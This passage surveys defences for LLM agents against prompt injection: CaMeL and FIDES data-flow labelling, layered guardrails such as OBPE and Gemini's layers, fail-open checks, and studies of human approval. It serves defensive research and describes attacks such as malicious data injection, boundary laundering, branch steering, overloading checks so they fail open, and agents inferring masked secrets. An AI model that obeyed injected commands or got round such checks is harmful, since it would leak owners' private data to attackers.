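FIDES also stores untrusted results in variables, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing a complete program. The planner can open a variable if it needs to read the contents. The context then becomes untrusted, much as in the coarser session gate, and the first policy blocks later calls that have serious consequences. It is safer to have the quarantined model answer a question about the variable with only "yes" or "no". A policy may let the planner act on that answer, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit.

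### "Send Bob the file he asked for"

Suppose the email assistant's owner makes this request, and Bob's latest message asks for the current price list. A CaMeL-style planner that has not read the message might write:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Bob")
name = extract(message, "the file Bob wants")
file = find_file(name)
send_email(to=contacts["Bob"], attachment=file)
```

The owner, Bob and Carol may all read the price list. The interpreter assigns these labels:

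| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's address, from the owner's contacts | trusted | owner, Bob |
| `message` | untrusted | owner, Bob |
| `name` | untrusted | owner, Bob |
| `file` | untrusted, because an untrusted name selected it | owner, Bob |

Carol may read the price list, but `file` also depends on Bob's private message, so the join removes Carol from the allowed readers of `file`. Suppose the policy on `send_email` requires the recipient to be trusted and allowed to read the attachment. Bob meets both conditions, so the email goes out.

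Suppose someone has tampered with Bob's message. If they added a command to forward the payroll to a stranger, the command has no effect, because only the quarantined model reads it and the program has no step that would carry it out.

If the message gives a false new address for Bob, this program ignores it and takes his address from the owner's contacts. If the planner had mistakenly written a program that takes the address from the message, the address would be untrusted and the interpreter would stop the program at `send_email`.

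If the message contains a request for the payroll file instead of the price list, the first three lines run normally and `file` holds the payroll. Bob isn't allowed to read it, so the interpreter again stops the program at `send_email`.

But if the message asks for last year's price list, which Bob may also read, every check passes. Bob receives the wrong file and might quote old prices to a customer. Kim and colleagues call this kind of attack malicious data injection. The policy could also require a trusted file name, but that would block every honest version of the request, because the owner let Bob choose the file. Someone who took over Bob's mailbox could also get any file Bob may read.

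The policy can also block an action the owner wants, such as sending Bob a file that Bob could not read before. FIDES can allow this if the owner names the file. The whole decision then comes from a trusted source, so FIDES can treat the disclosure as intentional.

### Noninterference and what it rules out

Noninterference is the strictest standard for such systems. It means that changing the secrets never changes what an outsider can observe. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible versions of the owner's data, and write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if they agree on everything public. Let *A*(*d*) be all that an outsider observes when the agent runs on *d*, with the same incoming emails each time. Noninterference requires:

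*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ ⇒ *A*(*d*₁) = *A*(*d*₂)

Noninterference compares two runs, so Schneider's monitors cannot enforce it. Many useful assistants also violate it by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's availability. The replies depend on a private calendar, so noninterference forbids them.

Dongol's alternative compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An injection counts as a leak only if it reveals something that no email could have made the reference agent reveal. An injected command that makes the assistant send the calendar leaks nothing by this standard, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. Adding a password-reset code to that reply would count as a leak.

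FIDES enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which takes the sequence of tool calls in a run as given and requires that they not copy secrets into public places. If *g* is the calls' combined effect on the data, then *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ must imply *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂). The property does not cover what an outsider could learn from which calls the agent chose to make.

A plan can leak private information when its choice of what to send depends on that information. This is called an implicit flow. In one of Dongol's examples, a quarantined model reads an email along with the owner's private notes and answers a question. The plan then sends an outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so checking their labels reveals no problem. However, a hostile email can make the answer depend on the notes. Each reply leaks only one bit, but an attacker who can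 get twenty such replies can work out a six-digit code, which has a million possible values.

CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this channel by also labelling values according to the conditions that produced them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL's interpreter can still miss some implicit flows, particularly when a branch that did not run would have changed a variable.

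Closing every channel can make an agent useless. Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that one agent with CaMeL-style labels is secure however the quarantined model behaves, provided the attacker cannot see refused requests. But the monitor in that example also refuses the honest reply.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. There were 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without policies, 21 on FIDES with its policies switched off, and none on FIDES with them on. The ordinary agent also had no successful attacks once the researchers added labels and policies to it. The advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks at the same level of security, except in the travel suite:

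| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with policies was 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

The zero depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could enter through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company labelling its own data has no list of the attacks it will face. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the researchers reclassified them after inspection. Their reasons for reclassifying attacks included that the policy allowed the action, or that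 the attack changed only the wording of a text. Changes to wording can still do harm, as the wrong price list does.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a successor to FIDES called Prudentia. Its planner receives the labels and policies, so it can avoid steps that the system would block. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73% of AgentDojo tasks and needed about 19 human approvals in total, while FIDES completed 76% and needed about 37. With o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks and FIDES 50%. An agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24%.

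Prudentia can also ask the owner to endorse a text, which makes the text trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the owner endorses it once instead of approving ten actions. But endorsement covers the whole email, including any hidden instruction that the owner overlooks.

The newest models already resist most of AgentDojo's attacks. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a version of the benchmark in which one agent delegates work to several specialists, with 949 attack cases per model:

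| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These attacks provide little evidence that CaMeL adds protection for the strongest models. The better argument for CaMeL is that its design also covers attacks that no benchmark includes. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 might not withstand stronger attacks that adapt to it.

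The few attacks that got through CaMeL exploited the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, had them summarised, and put the summary into its instructions for a notification agent. The database contained a hidden command to email the details to an outsider. The coordinator's planner never read the command, but the notification agent received it as part of its user's request and planned to carry it out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against it.

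On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two models by less than one further point on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had fixed its plan before it could see the data. None of these tests used data-flow policies, so the drops reflect only the protection of the plan, and adding policies might lower task completion further.

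### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that controls a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks normally looks at the screen before every action. A CaMeL planner can't, because the screen may show untrusted text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner instead writes branches in advance for whatever the screen might show, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. A quarantined vision model then answers yes-or-no questions about each screenshot and supplies coordinates for clicks. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

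On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically scored tasks without isolation. When the same model only read the screen for an isolated planner, the system completed 28% of those tasks with one attempt and 57% with up to five. The higher rate is achievable only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

Isolation prevents an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but not from influencing which of the existing steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues showed this with an attack they call branch steering, in which they made an advertisement look like a cookie banner. The plan already included a step for closing such banners, so the vision model returned the advertisement's coordinates and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

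Policies are hard to apply here because a click's arguments do not show what it will do. `click(640, 380)` might close a banner or confirm a payment. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using other models to check the first model's judgement, but each defence failed against some versions of the attack.

In the WASP browser benchmark, attacks on Kolluri and colleagues' ordinary agent succeeded in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. None succeeded against Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written.

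### Labels that only accumulate

Joining labels can add restrictions but never remove them. A digest of twenty emails, each with different recipients, may end up readable only by the owner, even if most of its contents are harmless. This effect, known as label creep, helps explain why the ordinary agent's completion rate on the Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20% when Costa and colleagues enforced policies. Variables reduce label creep by keeping restricted values out of the planner's context.

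Someone can also remove a label deliberately, either by endorsing untrusted data or by declassifying secret data so that more people may read it. Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia because whether it is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Instead, it prompts the owner to approve the particular message.

FIDES's two policies are short, but someone still has to decide which tools have serious consequences, which senders to trust and who may read each file. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without policies partly because their results would otherwise have depended on the policies they chose.

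Many developers may not need data-flow controls to enforce their company's rules, since Hong and colleagues found that simpler checks were enough for most of the rules that code could enforce. But those rules mostly concerned what an agent may do, and a simple check on a permitted call does not show whether an attacker chose one of its values.

### Six patterns, and plans that depend on the email

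In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to limit the influence of untrusted text and apply them to ten example applications. Each gives up some flexibility:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. | The agent cannot react to what it finds. |
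| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads untrusted data. | The agent cannot add a step later, and hostile text can still corrupt values. |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model processes each document, and the system combines the short answers. | The agent loses detail and connections between documents. A hostile document can still falsify its own answer. |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model directs a quarantined one through variables. | The model with tools cannot read the text it is working on. |
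| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL. | The program must anticipate every situation. |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes text, such as the user's prompt, once the model has used it. | Later steps cannot refer back to the deleted text. |

All six work poorly when the right action depends on the content of an untrusted text. Costa and colleagues found that the planner has to observe tool results in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

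The request "answer anything urgent" falls in between. A planner can write a loop in which the quarantined model marks each email as urgent or not and drafts replies to the urgent ones. With a longer list of permitted answers, the quarantined model could also choose whether to reply, forward the email or schedule a meeting.

If an urgent email asks the assistant to cancel a hotel booking, and the plan has no step for that, a CaMeL-style agent can't cancel it. A FIDES agent could read the email and work out what to do, but its context would then be untrusted and the policy would block the cancellation. The owner would have to approve the cancellation or, with Prudentia, endorse the email.

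## In what order should the layers run, and why do capability limits come first?

No single control covers every danger, so developers combine several in one agent, and they have to decide when each one acts.

### One request through eight layers

A full set of layers for the email assistant might run in this order:

1. Before the session, the developer chooses the tools and credentials. This assistant can read mail, save drafts and send messages. It has no delete tool, and its mailbox credential doesn't permit deletion either, so the mail server would reject a delete command that slipped past the harness.
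2. A capability gate compares each proposed call with the session's flags.
3. A rule check tests the call's arguments. Here, code refuses any recipient outside the address book.
4. When a call brings text back, patterns and a classifier screen it before the model receives it.
5. A second model judges the next proposed action against the owner's request.
6. The owner confirms any action that the gate has held.
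7. The call runs in an isolated environment that can connect only to the mail server.
8. The harness logs the call, each verdict and the result.

The owner types "answer anything urgent", and the model proposes to read the unread mail. The gate allows this and sets the untrusted and private flags, and a rule confirms that the call covers only the inbox. The harness fetches four messages. The classifier detects an injection in one, which the harness withholds from the model, but misses another, in which a stranger poses as the IT department and asks for copies of recent password-reset emails. In the two genuine messages, Bob asks which train the owner is catching, and Carol asks whether the owner can come to Thursday's meeting.

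The model now proposes three messages: one giving Bob the train time, one forwarding the password-reset emails to the stranger, and one telling Carol that the owner has a hospital scan on Thursday. The model found the appointment in a letter from a clinic, and the owner would not have wanted to share it.

| Layer, and what it checks | Train time to Bob | Password resets to the stranger | Hospital scan to Carol |
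|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gate: session flags and the label on the send tool | Holds for approval | Holds for approval | Holds for approval |
| Rule check: the recipient | Passes | Refuses | Passes |
| Judge: the owner's request and the full message | Passes | Not reached | Probably blocks |
| Owner: the recipient and the full message | Approves | Not reached | Refuses, if the judge missed it and the owner notices |
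| Network limits: the destination of the connection | Allow the mail server | Not reached | Not reached |
| Log | Records the sent message | Records the refusal | Records the refusal |

The rule check stops the theft even though the classifier missed the attack, and neither the judge nor the owner has to recognise it. The message to Carol breaks no rule about tools or recipients, so stopping it requires judging what it reveals. The network limits don't affect these messages because they would all leave through the permitted mail server. Those limits matter if, for example, a malicious attachment takes over the program that opens it and tries to contact another server.

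### Why structure comes first

If every layer can only refuse a call or pass it on, a call runs only when all of them pass it, so the order of the checks on a single call doesn't affect which calls run. The case for putting structural limits first therefore has to rest on how reliable they are, how much work they save the other layers, and what can no longer be undone by the time a later layer acts.

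*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) ranks constraints on a model by what it takes to break them. A constraint that appears only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or an injected text contradicts it. A constraint that code checks fails only if the check has a bug. A constraint built into the agent's capabilities does not fail, because the agent has no means of breaking it, assuming the developer has found every route to the same effect. Weng and colleagues examined 40 popular open-source agents and compared what each model call needed with what the code provided. Of the constraints that needed a capability limit, 25% had one, 40% had only a code check and 8% had only an instruction in the prompt.

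Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives an example of the weakest kind. If a user types "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block uploads, but the instruction exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

Structural limits also leave fewer decisions to the checks that can be wrong. The published algorithm for *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the agent has permission to use a tool before sending the call to a judge model, which avoids running the judge on calls that the harness would refuse anyway. Even with every layer on, the agents still behaved unsafely in 26% to 39% of scored runs, compared with 45% to 62% without protection. Most of the benchmark's tasks called for a refusal, and an agent may have permission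 to use a tool but still need to refuse a particular request.

The strongest reason to put capability limits first is that later checks can come too late. A filter on the assistant's final answer cannot recall an email already sent, or remove a password from a context the model has already read. OpenAI's developer documentation allows a check to run alongside the agent to save time, but recommends making the agent wait for the check when the cost or risk of starting it is too high. SafeHarness takes snapshots of files and memory and restores them after a confirmed attack, which repairs local damage but cannot recall a sent email.

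Early checks can also help with ordinary work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checking actions before they ran raised task success on its benchmark, because some wrong changes would have altered the records so that the agent could not finish the task.

All of this depends on how the layers' verdicts are combined. If a model's approval could overturn a rule's refusal, an attacker would only have to fool the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, therefore lets a mechanical rejection override a model's approval but never the reverse. Yang's combination of patterns and a judge followed the same principle.

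Structure alone is not enough, as Carol's message shows. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a trade-off between broad guardrails that enforce weakly and narrow ones that enforce strongly. They also warn that heavy layering can slow a system down and frustrate its users.

### The content check that must run early

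Incoming text needs screening before the model reads it, for the same reason that a filter on the final answer comes too late. Screening is fallible, and running it early doesn't mean the developer should rely on it most. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that buy and pay for things, lists input cleaning as its first layer and spending limits as its third. That order follows a transaction from the text that prompts it to the payment, and a developer could adopt it while still relying mainly on the spending limits.

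*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested early screening together with rules on tool calls. The researchers connected OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails, to a live Gmail test account, chat channels and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Across five models, between 10.7% and 29.6% of their attacks succeeded. They then added a filter on incoming text and a fixed policy that allowed, blocked or held each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, no attack reached its goal, and the defence interrupted only 1.00% of 899 tool calls on ordinary tasks. They tailored the defence to their own attacks, so the result shows that the combination can work in a live mailbox but gives little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who has studied it.

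### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

A larger experiment measured what several layers contribute and what happens when a check comes too late. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a checkpoint that runs outside the model, between an agent's tools and a company's systems. They work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of OBPE, so they have a commercial interest in the results. All their measurements come from a simpler, released prototype.

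OBPE is designed for agents whose credentials permit more than their jobs require. For example, an agent asked to summarise the issues in one engineering project may have a credential that lets it read many projects. Two policies narrow its access. The data owner writes one that sets the most any agent may do, and a separate policy for each agent can only remove permissions. OBPE refuses any call that no owner rule permits.

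When several rules apply, the most restrictive result wins. A refusal beats a hold, and a hold beats a permission. Suppose the agent asks for up to *n* issues that match a query *q*, and the owner's policy lets it receive the set of fields *F*ₛ. The agent's own policy adds the condition *t*, that the issue belongs to its team, along with a limit of 100 records and a set of fields *F*ₐ. OBPE then computes:

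- query = *q* ∧ *t*
- record limit = min(*n*, 100)
- fields returned = *F*ₛ ∩ *F*ₐ

Each operation keeps the tighter restriction and gives the same result whichever rule the software finds first. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the combined plan never permits more than the owner's policy would alone.

The stages run in a fixed order. Before contacting the company's system, OBPE decides whether the call may proceed and narrows the request. When the system returns data, OBPE drops forbidden records before it removes fields from the rest, because the test for a forbidden record may need a field that the agent must not receive. It then masks sensitive text in what remains.

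The proof assumes that the agent can't disguise its identity, that every relevant call passes through the checkpoint, and that the software describing each tool's data is accurate. Such descriptions often don't exist yet. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers declared the structure of their output.

### What happened in 3,621 trials

The researchers tested OBPE with 71 tasks on imitation versions of Jira, which tracks software work, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. They ran every task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, which gave 3,621 trials. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the model's context, if the final answer contained an exact protected value, or if a forbidden change took effect. The main comparison covers four models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

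| | No data-handling rules | Six rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

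The rules in the prompt made the agents more discreet in their answers but barely changed what they read or did. OBPE, which acted before the data reached the model, made a large difference.

OBPE also stopped many tasks. Fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because the ten tasks that OBPE was supposed to refuse and the two it was supposed to hold counted as unfulfilled. Only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through unchanged, so we can't tell from the study how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. A task counted as safely and usefully completed only if the agent did the permitted work without a failure and without revealing a protected fact through paraphrase. One language model judged both measures. A second judge was stricter about fulfilment but found a similar rise in safe and useful completion, from 22.1% to 54.4%.

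Many of the tasks were variants of one scenario. When each scenario counts equally, OBPE cuts the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raises the rate of safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). These effects are smaller than those in the table but still substantial. On 20 tasks, the researchers also had another model press the agent for up to 15 turns and adapt to its replies. Failures occurred in 74.9% of completed runs with prompt rules alone and 0.9% with OBPE.

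A separate comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested a second model that reviewed each message the agent wrote and could replace it, but had no control over the tools. The failure rate was 58.6% with this reviewer and 0.0% with OBPE. By the time the reviewer acted, the data was already in the context and any forbidden change had been made. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls, while OBPE needed none. The comparison is evidence against reviewing answers at the end, but not against a judge that examines tool calls before they run, as auto mode's does.

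### Adding one layer at a time

The researchers then built OBPE up in steps with the same model and the same prompt rules:

| Protection | Trials without a failure | Safe and useful completion |
|---|---|---|
| Record controls | 46.7% | 21.8% |
| Field removal added | 69.4% | 37.6% |
| Masking of whole fields and limits on writing added | 88.6% | 51.9% |
| Pattern masking added | 100.0% | 63.0% |

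Record controls limit which calls may run and which records they may return. Alone, they protected fewer than half the trials because a permitted record could still contain a sensitive field. Field removal then took out protected notes, and the next step hid email addresses in staff directories and blocked changes to guarded fields. After these steps, 11.4% of trials still failed. The remaining secrets were credentials in text the agent was allowed to read, such as a password in an issue description.

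No rule about records or fields could remove such a password without also removing the description. Pattern masking, a heuristic guardrail, searches the text for anything that looks like a credential and covers it. Millstone and colleagues promise only best effort from it, but it closed the last gap, and it had to search only the text that the structural layers had let through.

This is direct evidence that the two kinds of guardrail complement each other, although it comes from one model on one set of tasks. The 100% also depends on the secrets having recognisable formats, so a password written as an ordinary phrase could get past the patterns. Because the researchers added each layer on top of the earlier ones, the figures don't measure the effect of pattern masking alone.

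Some information leaked even with every layer on. In 1,065 such trials, four answers contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agent had worked it out from a visible name and the usual format of the organisation's addresses. In another trial, the agent could not read a masked email field but could still search by it. It searched for "@partner", "yara" and "singh", in that order, and reported two, one and one matches respectively. The counts revealed part of what the mask concealed, but the automatic measure recorded no failure. Preventing such inferences would require something closer to noninterference, which OBPE does not claim to provide.

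A fault in the imitation systems also affected query handling in 116 of the main trials. Excluding those trials changes the reduction in failures from 41.2 points to 40.5.

### Gemini's layers

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* (November 2026) describes a similar mixture in a consumer product. In its example, a user asks Gemini why last month's electricity bill was $389. To answer, Gemini has to read billing emails, visit the utility's website and run scripts on the downloaded statements.

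| Layer | What it does | Rule or model? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Runs the browser and code in isolated virtual machines | Structural control |
| Pre-planner classifiers | Scan emails, files and web pages before Gemini's planner reads them | Model |
| Model-level checks | Look for signs of injection as Gemini reads | Model |
| Outbound link rules | Restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to | Rule |
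| Policy Guardian | Inspects commands, scripts and file edits before they run | Rules for routine cases, a model judge for unclear or risky ones |
| Action Safety Agent | Compares changes on websites and in connected apps with the user's request, and asks for confirmation if the impact is high | Model, then the user |
| User takeover | Hands the browser to the user at sign-in pages | The user |

Suppose a spoofed email in the inbox contains instructions for Gemini to put private details into a link. The classifiers may catch the email. If they don't, the link rules still limit where Gemini can send the details. Google's stated reason for these rules is that no detector catches every injection attempt.

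Rules and models depend on each other more closely in the later layers. Policy Guardian's rules let routine commands through without the judge's review, so a rule that defined "routine" too broadly would let through commands that the judge should review. The Action Safety Agent instead relies on a model to decide which actions have enough impact to require confirmation, and that model could mistake a consequential action for a routine one and let it run unconfirmed. A fixed rule that held every payment would avoid that mistake but cause more interruptions. Google says its red teams attacked the whole system before launch, but it gives no success rates.

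### When a check gives no answer

When a check crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, it fails closed if the harness blocks the action and fails open if the harness lets the action run. If a check fails open, an attacker who can overload it until it times out can get past it, so failing closed is safer for actions with serious consequences.

Products differ in what they do by default when a check returns no answer. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building company agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service for approval. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the call goes ahead if no answer arrives within one second, although administrators can choose to block it instead. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library calls the default setting "fail-safe", but it fails open, meaning that the software reports no violation and carries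 on if a guardrail can't run. Developers have to turn on a stricter mode to get an error. Claude Code denies the action when its server returns no verdict.

One check that fails open can disable others. Weng and colleagues found an example in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent. An optional component uses a model to check whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the component returns "allow". Five of the six paths through its code return "allow". Two later guards would block the call if a checker reported an error, but the component has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. Weng and colleagues found some form of fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 agents they studied.

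Failing closed has drawbacks. In *Governed MCP* (2026), every tool call has to pass a model-based safety check, so if that check stops working, all tool calls across the system stop until it recovers. Failing closed also offers no protection when the check works normally but returns a confident wrong answer. A formal guardrail can also be unable to decide. LeanGuard, the system by Sankar and colleagues, refuses any call whose effect it cannot fully determine, including general shell commands and market orders without a price. This preserves its guarantee but also stops harmless calls.

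Refusing every action can be dangerous if the agent controls a machine. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots directed by language models, fails closed for ordinary actions but authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, relieving a dangerous force or calling for help. A separate, narrow policy covers these emergency actions, and a crash of the main check never causes the robot to carry out the model's original command.

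The email assistant can do the same. If the judge times out, the harness saves the reply as a draft and tells the owner. If the screening classifier fails, the harness doesn't show the new message to the model and leaves it in the inbox for the owner to read. If nobody answers a confirmation request, it expires and counts as a refusal, as in OBPE's design. An approval covers only the exact message the owner saw.

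## How much protection does each extra layer add?

Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions have a combined miss rate of 1% only if they err independently, meaning that a dangerous action that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Developers often justify stacking checks by multiplying their miss rates, which assumes this independence.

### Combining the error rates

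Suppose two checks, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 dangerous tool calls, and each misses 100. If B's misses are spread evenly, B misses ten of the 100 calls that A missed, so ten calls (1%) get past both. But the calls that A misses may also be harder for B to catch. If B misses half of them, 50 calls (5%) get past both. B's overall miss rate is still 10%, because it misses only 50 of the other 900 calls. Testing B alone therefore can't show how much protection it adds to A. To measure that, a developer has to run both checks on the same calls and count the ones that both miss.

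Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. If each check misses 10% of the time, both miss 1% of the time when ρ is 0, 5% when ρ is about 0.44, and 10% when ρ is 1. At ρ = 1, the second check adds no protection.

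False alarms combine differently because, if either check can block a call, a harmless call goes through only when both checks pass it. Two independent checks with false-positive rates of 2% block 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, of harmless calls, and five such checks block almost 10%. Overlap lowers these totals, because checks that flag the same harmless calls block fewer of them overall.

A developer can also require both checks to agree before the harness blocks anything. This reverses both effects, as the figures for two independent checks show:

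| Rule | Dangerous calls missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either check can block | 1% | 4% |
| Both checks must agree to block | 19% | 0.04% |

Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action only if both its quick filter and its slower review flag it. In Anthropic's March figures, adding the review cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised missed overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. This means the review cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms but also released about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had caught.

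### The study of 1,053 testers

Many designs treat human approval as the final layer. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval and auto mode that is detailed enough to work out how much protection one would add to the other.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode blocked.

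Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

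Auto mode alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. If the harness had also blocked every command that the testers refused, it would have missed 110, or 10.4%. The testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, refusing 5.2% of them compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the two layers' errors had been independent, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 missed commands, or about 16, and the joint miss rate would have been 9.5%.

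The 5.2% is based on only six refusals. If the 116 cases were a random sample, the testers' true refusal rate on such commands could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which is still below 13.6%. But Anthropic does not state how many different dangerous commands it used. If most of the 116 misses came from two or three commands shown to many testers, the 5.2% is a poor guide to the refusal rate on other commands. The evidence that the errors overlapped is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that these testers would have added little protection, because even 16 refusals would have left a joint miss rate of 9.5%.

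Giving people the final decision can also reduce protection. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If auto mode had referred the blocked commands to them and they had answered the same way, the combined system would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. This estimate is pessimistic because a warning from auto mode might have made them more careful.

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This suggests fatigue or habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have approved more readily from the start. Anthropic's data on ordinary use shows that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which is also consistent with habit.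 But most permission prompts are for safe commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness.

The study has other limits. Anthropic sells auto mode, which did better than the testers. Testers had nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer responsible for a live database may read more carefully. The commands inserted into prompts may have had little to do with the task, and a judge that compares actions with the user's request would catch such commands more easily. Anthropic published no matching count of the harmless commands that testers and auto mode refused, so the study compares only their misses.

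### When people catch more

People caught a much larger share of dangers in other studies. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a programming agent's commands under time pressure. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

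| Study and arrangement | How common the unsafe actions were | Share of them that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompts with history and consequences | 6 of 12 | 24% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| scalex.dev, timed game | About a third | About a third |

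The approval rate was lower in every study where unsafe actions were common. Unsafe actions are rare in real work, so Anthropic's study is the most realistic of the four in this respect. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of danger, so the table can't show how much of the difference in approval rates is due to how rare unsafe actions were.

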